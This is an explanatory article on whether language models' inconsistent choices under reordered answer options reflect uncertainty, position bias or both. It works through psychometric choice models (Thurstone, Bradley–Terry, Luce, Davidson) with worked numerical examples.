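# Does inconsistency under answer reordering measure a language model's real uncertainty?

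## What a reordering test records and what uncertainty can mean

Language models often answer by choosing from a list, as when they take multiple-choice exams, judge which of two responses is better, or choose between outcomes in studies of their preferences. The order of the options carries no information about which is best, but changing it sometimes changes the model's choice. In a reordering test, a researcher asks a model the same question with its options in two or more orders and compares the content it chooses. Some researchers use changes in the choice to measure how unsure the model is. Others treat them as a fault in how models handle lists, with little bearing on what a model knows or prefers.

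Suppose a researcher asks a model "Which metal melts at the higher temperature?" twice, once with hafnium (the correct answer) listed first and once with zirconium first. If the model must choose one of the two metals each time, there are four possible pairs of answers.

| Result | Choice when hafnium comes first | Choice when zirconium comes first | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium twice | Hafnium | Hafnium | No |
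| Zirconium twice | Zirconium | Zirconium | No |
| First slot twice | Hafnium | Zirconium | Yes |
| Second slot twice | Zirconium | Hafnium | Yes |

A model flips when it chooses different content after only the order of the options has changed. A model that replies "A" both times has flipped, because A stood for a different metal each time. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) give a three-option example in which GPT-3 assigned its highest probability to "A" both when A was pizza and when A was French beans. A model that chooses zirconium both times has not flipped, although it is wrong each time.

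Both kinds of flip occur in practice. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that judge texts, the judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, chose the second slot in both orders in 4.2%, and kept their verdict in 64.8%. The remaining 16% were presumably comparisons with a tie in one of the orders. Other judges favor the second slot. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 794 cases where it chose the second slot in both orders and one where it chose the first slot in both.

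### Measures for more than two orders

Four options can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports a model's answers to one four-option question in all 24. The model had to pick out which of two scenarios show the narrator doing something clearly wrong. In one, the narrator brakes hard to miss a ball in the road, and in the other, the narrator teaches children to play the xylophone. The model chose "both" 8 times, "only the first" 11 times, "only the second" 5 times and never "neither".

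The flip rate of a set of questions is the share of questions with at least one flip, and this question would count towards it. The agreement share is the most frequent answer's share of all orders, here 11/24, or 46%. Robinson and colleagues introduced it under the name "proportion of plurality agreement". Entropy takes in the whole spread of answers. If option *i* receives a share *pᵢ* of the orders, the entropy is

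H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

This equals 0 bits when the model always chooses the same content and 2 bits when its choices are spread evenly across four options. For the xylophone question, it is about 1.52 bits.

None of these measures depends on correctness. Most people would say that neither narrator did anything wrong, which is the one answer the model never gave. If it had chosen "both" in all 24 orders, its agreement would have been perfect. The measures also don't show why a model's answers vary. A model that always picks the first slot chooses each of four options in exactly 6 of the 24 orders, so it has the lowest possible agreement share (25%) and the highest possible entropy, even though anyone who knows the order can predict its answer with certainty.

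Similar names can cover different quantities. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a "consistency" score that is the share of pairs with the same choice in both orders, but for four-option questions it is the agreement share. A model that always picks the first slot would score 0% on pairs and 25% on four-option questions. Entropy can also be calculated from either a model's choices or its probabilities. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) averages the probability of each option over all orders and takes the entropy of the averages. If a model gives hafnium 60% in both orders of a pair and always returns the likelier option, the entropy of its choices is zero, while the entropy of its averaged probabilities is 0.97 bits.

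The flip rate also rises with the number of orders tried. A model might give the same answer to each question in 22 of the 24 orders and one other answer in the remaining two. A researcher who picks two orders at random would find flips on 16% of the questions. That figure rises to 45% with six orders, 57% with eight and 100% with all 24, even though the model and its 92% agreement share stay the same.

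Published tests differ in how many answer orders they try. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, compared the original order with one shuffle. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tried six orders, and they warn that results should be compared between papers only when the number of orders is the same. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tried eight orders on 1,700 questions with two versions of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. The eighth order produced the first wrong answer on 11 questions for one version and 8 for the other. The number of options also matters. With a single shuffle, Huang and colleagues found that the flip rate of the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty, on a task of classifying bank customers'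 queries.

### Slots, letters and chance

A model has position bias if it tends to choose an option because of its position in the list, and label bias if it tends to choose an option because of its label, such as the letter A. The usual swap changes position and label together, so it can't separate the two biases. For example, changing "A. hafnium, B. zirconium" to "A. zirconium, B. hafnium" gives each metal a new position and a new letter. Using "B. zirconium, A. hafnium" instead would change only the positions, and "B. hafnium, A. zirconium" would change only the letters.

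Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to each of four positions. Some models did worse when it was at D, but D is also the last position, and they note that their method cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the position. Zheng and colleagues did separate them, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained to answer consistently. On JudgeBench, a set of paired responses, the model's choice stayed the same in 79.0% of cases when only the labels changed and in 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another set of pairs, the figures were 62.8% and 66.9%, so neither bias was larger on both sets.

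Chance can also change an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate step, the decoder, either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the decoder should always take the most probable token. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that commercial services are not strictly deterministic even at this setting. A same-order control repeats a question with its order unchanged to measure how often the answer changes by chance alone.

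Stable accuracy is a poor substitute for that control, because individual answers can change in both directions and cancel out in the total. Lelièvre and colleagues ran 899 questions 20 times on eight models, and the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.43%. This shows that the total score is repeatable, but not that individual answers are. When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options, one version of Jev lost 113 right answers and gained 120, a net gain of only seven.

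For pairs, let *p* be the probability that the model chooses hafnium, the same in both orders, and let the two answers be independent. The model then chooses the first slot twice with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and the second slot twice with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. The two kinds of flip should therefore be equally common, and their combined probability is at most one half, reached at *p* = 0.5. The lopsided counts in *PRIMEAPE* and *BayesJudge* are hard to explain by chance alone. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) apply the one-half limit to four families of open models acting as judges, whose verdicts reversed on 55.4% of pairs. They conclude that the order itself must have had a systematic effect. Order can still affect a model that passes both checks, because it may favour the first slot on some questions and the second on others, and these effects can balance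 out over a set.

Graded verdicts give more information than a bare choice. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores a judge's verdict from +2 (the response in the first slot is much better) to −2 (the response in the second slot is much better). It models the score as *q* + *b* when a given response comes first and −*q* + *b* when it comes second, where *q* is the judge's preference for that response over the other and *b* is its bias toward the first slot. Half the difference between the two scores gives *q*, and half the sum gives *b*. A judge that returns +2 and then 0 has *q* = 1 and *b* = 1. The calculation assumes equal steps between verdicts, and capping scores at ±2 can distort the results.

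### Four meanings of uncertainty

"The model is uncertain" can mean quite different things. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more knowledge would reduce it. A model whose training data barely mention hafnium may have no good grounds for choosing between the two metals, and a table of melting points would provide the answer.

Some questions have several defensible answers. Whether China or the United States is the larger country depends on whether one counts coastal waters, so even a model that knew every relevant figure would have no single right option to choose. Benchmarks sometimes include such questions. Lelièvre and colleagues inspected the roughly 10% of their exam questions that most models got wrong. They found some with more than one possible correct answer, along with other flaws, and dropped the flawed questions from the final set.

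Indifference means having no preference, or almost none, between two options, even with full knowledge of both. A model could be indifferent between saving ten people in one town and ten similar people in another, and no further fact would help it choose. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) poses moral choices and scores uncertainty separately from inconsistency across orders, so a model can be close to evenly split in every order and still be consistent across them.

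How much a model's answers vary between runs depends on the decoder as well as the model. If a model puts 90% on hafnium and 10% on zirconium, a decoder that samples from those probabilities will return zirconium about once in ten runs. At temperature 0, the decoder would return hafnium every time, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

### Calibration and discrimination

Anyone who proposes flips as a measure of uncertainty has to show that they track something, and the usual test for questions with a right answer is whether they track correctness. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right, so about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has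 a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking.

Consider ten answers, six right and four wrong, and two ways of scoring them.

| | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident score | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.32 |

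The calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The flat score is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the answers are right, but a user can't use it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The overconfident score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but all four answers it scores at 0.90 are wrong. A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores and calibration only on their levels.

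An agreement share can serve as a confidence score in this sense. It might rank answers well even if a share of 92% did not mean a 92% chance of being right. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that good calibration did not protect against bias. They tested eight models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text, and all eight changed verdicts when two responses swapped places. A well-calibrated model can still show order effects because calibration is an average over many questions, and confidence that is too high in one order can offset confidence that is too low in another.

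### Three readings of a flip

On the uncertainty reading, a flip is a sign that the model does not know the answer or has no firm preference. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* uses sensitivity to order as one measure of a model's uncertainty and compares it with the share of students who answer correctly. *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) uses the same measure to estimate how hard a question is. If this reading is right, flips should be rare when the model knows the answer and should help identify its errors.

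Under the bias reading, flips measure position bias, or label bias where the letters change too. Zheng and colleagues define selection bias, their term for the two biases together, to include any systematic change of choice under reordering. If this reading is right, flips should tend towards particular slots and occur even on questions where one option is clearly better.

According to the combined reading, which goes back to a conjecture in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), a model's answer flips when the model favors a position and the gap between two options is small. The gap is the difference between the options in whatever the model responds to, such as plausibility or value. If being listed first adds one point, an option that is two points better wins in either position, but an option that is half a point better wins only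 when it is listed first.

Flips are more common when a model is less confident. *Maya a1* (2026) divided 951 questions into thirds by a model's confidence and found flips on 54% of the least confident third, 16% of the middle third and 8% of the most confident third. Both the uncertainty reading and the combined reading predict this pattern, but they differ on models with no position bias. Under the combined reading, such a model could assign two options nearly equal probability and still never flip, if its decoder always picks the more likely one.

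## Theory without position: latent strength and response noise

Psychologists have long used inconsistent answers to measure how close two things seem to the person judging them. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone observed that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times does not always prefer the same one. He used these changes as data. If a person prefers one sample 55% of the time, the two must seem closer than a pair where the split is 95% to 5%.

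The models that grew out of this idea separate latent strength from response noise. Each option's latent strength is an unobserved value that stays the same from one occasion to the next, while response noise makes the choices vary. None of the classic models has a term for position, so they describe a chooser unaffected by the order of the options.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In Thurstone's account, the impression an option makes on a person varies each time they consider it. For option *i*, the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean *Sᵢ*, the latent strength, and standard deviation *σᵢ*, which Thurstone called the "discriminal dispersion". When choosing between two options, the person compares their impressions at that moment and picks the option with the larger one.

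The difference between two normally distributed impressions is also normal. Its mean is the gap, *S₁ − S₂*, and its standard deviation is

σ₁₂ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two impressions on the same occasion. The probability of choosing option 1 is therefore

P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / σ₁₂)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Thurstone wrote the law in the other direction, to get from an observed proportion of choices to a gap.

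The correlation *r* accounts for influences that affect both options at once. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting samples, which makes *r* positive and reduces the noise in the comparison. If one sample looks unusually good, the other may look worse by contrast, which makes *r* negative.

Thurstone described five versions of the law, each with stronger assumptions than the one before. The simplest, Case V, assumes zero correlation and equal dispersion for all options. If that dispersion is the unit of measurement, the gap is √2 times the z-score for the observed proportion. For example, an option that wins 76% of the time has a z-score of about 0.707, which gives a gap of about 1.

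Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse measurement and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. In an example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, three specimens, A, B and C, have increasing dispersions, each one and a half times the last. The gap between B and C is also one and a half times the gap between A and B. Judges would prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, because the extra noise offsets the extra distance. A researcher who assumed equal dispersions would therefore report two equal gaps. The same error could occur with a language model if it responded less steadily to vaguely worded options than to precise ones.

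### Bradley and Terry's model, and Luce's axiom

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that goes straight from strengths to probabilities. Each option has a positive strength *πᵢ*, and

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An option with three times the strength of its rival wins 75% of the time. In a later review of the field, Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same formula in 1929 to rate chess players. If *uᵢ* is the logarithm of *πᵢ*, the formula becomes

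P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

so the probability again depends on a gap, this time through a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from a condition on choices among any number of options. Luce's choice axiom concerns what happens when some options drop out of a list. If *C* is the full list and *S* is a shorter one taken from it, the axiom requires that

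P_S(i) = P_C(i) / Σ P_C(j), summing over every *j* in *S*

In other words, the remaining options keep their relative shares. Luce proved that choices satisfy this condition exactly when each option has a positive number *vᵢ* such that

P_S(i) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ, again summing over *S*

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The axiom implies independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on the other options. Suppose hafnium has *v* = 6 and zirconium has *v* = 2, so a model chooses hafnium 75% of the time. Adding tin with *v* = 2 changes the probabilities to 60%, 20% and 20%, but hafnium is still three times as likely as zirconium.

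This assumption is doubtful when the new option closely resembles an old one. If someone is equally likely to choose a cup of coffee or a cup of tea, Luce's formula predicts that they will choose coffee two times in three when a second, identical cup of coffee is added. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions that have two nearly identical wrong answers.

When do Thurstone's and Luce's models agree? Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, considered a family of models in which each option's impression is its strength plus independent noise, with the same noise distribution for every option. Holman and Marley had already shown that one distribution, the double exponential, gives exactly Luce's probabilities:

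F(x) = exp(−e^−x)

Yellott proved that the Gumbel distribution is the only noise distribution that produces Luce's choice rule when people choose among three or more options as well as between pairs. For pairs alone, other distributions also work, because only the difference between the two noise terms matters and several distributions give that difference the same logistic distribution.

Normal noise never reproduces Luce's model exactly, but with pairs it comes very close. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Under Luce's model the odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. In Case V the distances in standard deviations add up, which gives 91.1%. Telling these two figures apart would take several thousand judgments of that one pair.

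Within this family of models, Yellott also derived Luce's axiom from a weaker condition. A person offered one coffee, one tea and one milk should be just as likely to choose coffee when offered ten identical cups of each. Only double exponential noise guarantees this for any number of copies.

### Strength and noise share one scale

Choices depend on the ratio of the gap to the noise. In the table below, the noise is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

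| Gap | Noise | Gap divided by noise | Chance of choosing the stronger option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

No amount of choice data can distinguish the first row from the second. Yellott proved that in Case V, whatever mean, variance and correlation the noise terms share, independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1 gives exactly the same choice probabilities once the strengths are rescaled. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every strength leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

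Researchers set the zero point and the unit by convention. Thurstone set one option's strength to zero and used its dispersion as the unit. Bradley and Terry required the strengths *πᵢ* to add up to one. This fixes only the zero point, since multiplying every *πᵢ* by a constant adds the same amount to every logarithm. The unit comes from the standard logistic curve built into their formula. Thurstone later described the law's unit of measurement as "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

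A convention is enough for comparisons within one set of choices. If the noise is the same for every pair, a researcher can say that one gap is twice as large as another. Comparing two models is harder. Suppose one model prefers the better of two summaries 98% of the time and another 84% of the time. The second model might register half the difference in quality, or the same difference with twice the noise.

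Deciding between these explanations requires a further assumption. The researcher could assume that the two models are equally noisy, but would need to defend that. Alternatively, the researcher could find anchor pairs whose gap is plausibly the same for both models. If the second model is also less consistent on those pairs, noise becomes the more likely explanation.

Larger sets of options can show which options produce the noisiest impressions. Thurstone calculated that this requires at least five options, whose ten pairs provide ten equations for nine unknowns (four strengths, four dispersions and one shared correlation). The overall unit of the scale is still set by convention.

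With language models, researchers can often control one source of noise directly. When a model's answer is a single token, the model computes a score *zᵢ* for each possible answer, and a decoder running at temperature *T* chooses among the permitted answers with probabilities

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Softmax sampling with a temperature has the same form as the version of Luce's model in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017), where a parameter *β* sets the amount of noise. If one answer's score is one point higher than the other's, the language model chooses it 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 62% of the time at temperature 2.

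The known temperature fixes the unit only in terms of the model's own scores. These measure how readily the model produces an answer, and a one-point difference need not reflect the same difference in plausibility or value in two models. Adding an option to the prompt can also change the other options' scores, so a language model may violate independence from irrelevant alternatives even though its decoder follows Luce's formula.

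### Why small gaps should mean frequent changes

Thurstone's formula gives the chance *p* of choosing the stronger option, and two independent answers then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Gap divided by noise | Chance of choosing the stronger option | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

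This is the best theoretical case for treating inconsistency as a sign that two options are close in strength. Changes are most frequent when the options are equally strong and become rare as the gap grows. A researcher can also estimate the gap from the change rate. For example, a rate of 27% implies a gap about as large as the noise. The exact shape of the noise hardly matters for ranking pairs by closeness, because in all of these models the stronger option's chance of winning rises with the gap. If the noise is the same for every pair, the pairs with more changes are the closer ones.

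However, the estimates can be very imprecise. Widening the gap from zero to a quarter of the noise lowers the change rate only from 50% to 48%. When the gap is large, changes are so rare that a few answers cannot show how large it is. According to Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, the law applies ideally to a single observer who makes several hundred judgments of each pair, but a reordering test with two orders supplies only two.

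Averaging over many questions gives a steadier figure but doesn't show how the gaps vary between questions. A change rate of 10% could come from a model that chooses the stronger option about 95% of the time on every question, or from one that guesses on a fifth of the questions and gives the same answer every time on the rest.

The theory is also a problem to apply to reordering because its models have no term for position. In these models, swapping the options is just another repetition of the question, so they predict as many changed answers in a same-order control as in a reordering test. If a language model always gives the same answer when the order is fixed but changes its answer when the options are swapped, random variation between repetitions can't be the reason.

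Flips could still reflect uncertainty if the order is itself a source of noise. Each order might slightly change the impression each option makes, much as each new occasion did for Thurstone's judges. The 24 orders would then act as 24 occasions, and flips would show which options are close in strength. This works only if the disturbances favor the competing options evenly across the orders tried and are about equally large from one question to the next. A steady advantage for the first slot has to be described separately, with a position term, a number that raises or lowers the chance of choosing whichever option comes first.

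### Choice probability and degree of belief

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model chooses an answer would not show how strongly the model believes it is right, because that frequency also depends on the rule that turns beliefs into answers. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 60% for hafnium and 40% for zirconium, and its token probabilities match these figures exactly. How often its answers change still depends on the sampling temperature.

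| Temperature | Chance of answering hafnium | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 28% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The belief is the same in every row. The choice models can't fit the last row with a finite gap, because under any of the usual noise distributions the weaker option would still have some chance of winning. Yellott excludes probabilities of 0 and 1 by convention. Bradley notes that when some options always beat the others, the estimated strength of the losers falls to zero. Taken at face value, the answers at temperature 0 would imply an infinitely strong preference for hafnium.

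The same problem arises with four options. If a model has no position bias, gives one option a 60% probability in every order, and always returns its top answer, its answer will be the same in all 24 orders. Yet if its 60% confidence is well calibrated, 40% of such answers will be wrong. A model can also be confident but inconsistent. One that gives an answer a 95% probability at temperature 1 would change its answer between repetitions about 30% of the time at temperature 2.

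Similarly, a consistent preference can be weak. A person offered either $10 or $10.01 might take the larger sum every time, although the difference is worth almost nothing. The consistency shows only that the difference in value is large compared with the noise in the person's choices. This matters for research that fits Thurstone-style utilities to language models' choices between outcomes.

Reading token probabilities directly removes the randomness of the decoder, but it doesn't turn the probabilities into justified beliefs. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as fear of immigration. They note that token probabilities are often poorly calibrated and concentrated on the most likely answer. In their tests, two Llama models of different sizes both gave many texts a 6, but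 the larger model put much more probability on its chosen rating. The larger model would therefore look more certain under repeated sampling, whether or not its ratings were better.

### Testing the assumptions

The choice models can fail to fit the data because they use a few strengths to explain many comparisons. Ten options form 45 pairs, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free strengths to match all 45 choice probabilities. Bradley describes a test that compares the model's fit with that of a model that gives each pair its own unrestricted probability.

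Bradley applies it to a taste test of four variations of a product, with 372 comparisons. The estimated strengths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, which imply that the second variation would beat the first about 116 times in 140. It won 112. The overall test statistic was 2.02 with two degrees of freedom. If the model were correct, a discrepancy at least that large would arise by chance about 36% of the time, so the data gave no reason to reject it. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits food and consumer tests well. When it doesn't, one or more of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack.

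For choices between pairs, Luce's model also makes a prediction that researchers can check on any three options:

P(i over j) × P(j over k) × P(k over i) = P(j over i) × P(k over j) × P(i over k)

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that real datasets rarely include every possible pair or list of options. Their conditions for the Luce rule apply to whatever lists a dataset contains and allow for options that nobody ever chooses. Allowing for such options would suit language models, which often give the same answer every time.

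*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) presents a test for the wider Thurstone family. The researcher specifies the curve that links gaps in strength to choice probabilities, and the test measures how far the observed choices lie from the best-fitting set of strengths. When every pair appears in the data, the smallest departure that can be reliably detected is proportional to 1/√(*nk*), where *n* is the number of options and *k* is the number of comparisons per pair. Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes four times as many comparisons per pair.

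A good fit does not show which kind of noise produced the data. Yellott discusses a large set of pair data that Case V, Luce's model and a third model all fitted very well. Other tasks can distinguish the models. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) reports an experiment in which two students judged the loudness of eight sounds using eight response categories, first under neutral conditions and then with payoffs that biased their responses. Their judgments did not depart significantly from the Thurstone model but departed substantially from Luce's, especially with the payoffs.

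Combining data from different sources can also hide strong preferences. Bradley recounts an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge made 15 comparisons. The first chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 were close because the judges had different tastes, and they showed no clear preference (a test statistic of 1.07 with two degrees of freedom). The disagreement between the judges was much clearer (8.30, also with two degrees of freedom).

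Makur and Singh note that Thurstone-type models treat "*i* against *j*" and "*j* against *i*" as the same comparison, so they can't represent effects such as home advantage in sport. Suppose a language model always chooses whichever option comes first, and a researcher pools equal numbers of answers from both orders. Every option wins exactly half of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits these data perfectly by giving all the options equal strength, so the language model appears indifferent between them. The researcher can detect the bias only by analyzing the two orders separately or adding a position term.

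## Theory with position: when bias can be told from a weak preference

In 1977, Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver gave the Bradley–Terry model a position term by adding a constant to the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). According to *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), the constant can represent home advantage or the benefit of playing white in chess. For a language model, it can represent the benefit of coming first in a list:

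P(first-shown option) = σ(gap + β)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is the logistic curve, and the gap is the first-shown option's strength minus the other's. The position term β favors the first slot when positive and the second when negative. Swapping the options reverses the sign of the gap but leaves β unchanged, so comparing answers in both orders can separate the two.

### What the direction of flips reveals

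Suppose a model finds hafnium and zirconium equally plausible and has no position bias. The gap and the position term are both 0, so the model chooses each metal with probability σ(0) = 0.5 in either order. If its two answers are independent, each of the four possible pairs of answers has probability 0.25, and the model flips half the time.

Now suppose that hafnium is stronger by 2 and the position term is also 2. When hafnium comes first, both work in its favor, and the model chooses it with probability σ(2 + 2) = 0.982. When zirconium comes first, the gap is −2 and the position term cancels it, so the model chooses each metal with probability σ(−2 + 2) = 0.5. The probabilities of the two kinds of flip are:

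- First slot twice: 0.982 × 0.5 = 0.491
- Second slot twice: 0.018 × 0.5 = 0.009

These also add up to 0.5. The table shows both cases, along with one where only the gap is 2 and one where only the position term is 2.

| Gap | Position term | Hafnium twice | Zirconium twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
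| 2 | 2 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 21% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 79% |

The flip rate cannot distinguish the indifferent model in the first row from the biased model with a clear preference in the second. It is 50% whenever the gap and the position term are the same size, however large they are.

The direction of the flips does distinguish them. The odds of choosing the first slot are e^(gap + β) when hafnium comes first and e^(−gap + β) when zirconium does. Multiplying these odds gives the ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips, and the gap cancels out:

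first slot twice / second slot twice = e^(2β)

Similarly, the ratio of "hafnium twice" to "zirconium twice" is e^(2 × gap), regardless of the position term. We can therefore estimate the bias from the direction of the flips and the preference from the direction of the consistent answers.

A single first-slot flip is weak evidence of bias, because it is only about twice as likely in the second row of the table as in the first. But if a researcher repeats the test and the first ten flips all favor the first slot, the evidence is much stronger, since the biased model would produce that run 83% of the time and the unbiased model about 0.1% of the time.

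Because the ratio doesn't depend on the gap, researchers can also pool flips from questions with different gaps, provided the position term is the same for all of them. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 794 second-slot flips and one first-slot flip in *BayesJudge*, which would imply a position term of about −3.3, although an estimate that rests on a single first-slot flip is rough. With that position term, an option would need an advantage of 3.3 to win half the time from the first slot. The same advantage would win 96% of comparisons without position bias, so a flip by such a judge is compatible with a strong preference.

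The same position term may not apply to every question. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* lets the order effect vary with the average strength of the two players. A language model's position term could likewise vary with the subject or length of the options, and pooling flips across questions would hide that variation.

### A constant push or a default slot

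A position term gives the first slot the same bonus on every question. Alternatively, the model may compare the options without bias and use a default slot only when it is undecided. Flips would then be much better evidence of indifference, and some researchers have proposed that models express indifference this way.

With little noise, the two rules produce the same answers. Under a constant push of 1 toward "A", the model picks "A" in both orders whenever the two options are within 1 of each other. So does a model that is undecided whenever the gap is below 1 and picks "A" when undecided.

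Inside this band, a gap of 0 and a gap of 0.9 are indistinguishable. A flip shows only that the gap is smaller than the push, or smaller than the minimum required for a decision. It implies a weak preference only if we have separate reason to think the band is narrow.

Noise does not necessarily separate the rules either. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes a common model of ties, which adds noise to the gap and counts the result as a tie if the noisy difference lies within a threshold *τ* of zero. If a language model assigned every tie to the first slot, it would choose that slot whenever the noisy difference was above −*τ*. With logistic noise, the probability of this is σ(gap + *τ*). The threshold therefore acts exactly like a position term, and no number of forced choices could distinguish this kind of default from a constant push. *On Extending Direct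 Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes the same shift in Rao and Kupper's 1967 tie model.

Davidson's tie model of 1970 makes a different prediction. If the options have Bradley–Terry strengths *π*₁ and *π*₂, the probability of a tie is

P(tie) = *δ*√(*π*₁*π*₂) / (*π*₁ + *π*₂ + *δ*√(*π*₁*π*₂))

where *δ* sets how common ties are. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain, this adds only one parameter and remains consistent with Luce's axiom. They also extend it to comparisons of more than two options.

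Suppose *δ* = 2 and all ties go to the first slot. Two equally strong options tie half the time, so the first slot wins 75% of comparisons, which corresponds to a position term of 1.10. For options with a gap of 4, the position term is 1.50. A constant push would give the same position term at both gaps. But the difference is modest, and it depends on Davidson's formula correctly describing the model's ties.

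Psychologists have met this problem in experiments where people compare two sights or sounds. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, divide the possible differences between the two impressions into three regions. The person chooses the first stimulus in one region, chooses the second in another, and is undecided in the region between them. If undecided people have to choose, they guess, and their guesses may favor one position.

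García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 sets of responses with known boundaries between the regions. They could not estimate the boundaries well from forced choices, because different combinations of boundaries and guessing bias fitted the data equally well. The estimates were much more accurate when the simulated observers could report that they were undecided.

Several observations could help to separate the two rules in language models:

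| Observation | Prediction of a constant push | Prediction of a default slot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the answer "undecided" | The favored slot still wins more of the remaining choices | The slot preference mostly disappears from the remaining choices |
| Plot the first slot's share of choices against the gap | The usual S-shaped curve, moved sideways | A flat stretch around zero, if the default is only partial |
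| Compare token probabilities in both orders on pairs with a wide gap | The log-odds shift as much as on close pairs | No shift, if the only randomness comes from the decoder |
| Tell the model which slot to choose when undecided | Flips mostly keep their direction | Flips move to the named slot |

The curve has a separate flat stretch only if the model sometimes chooses each slot when undecided. *Stuck on a Plateau?* describes the same pattern in people judging which of two signals came first, where a response-bias parameter sets the height of the plateau. If a language model chose the first slot 80% of the time when undecided, its curve would level off near 80%.

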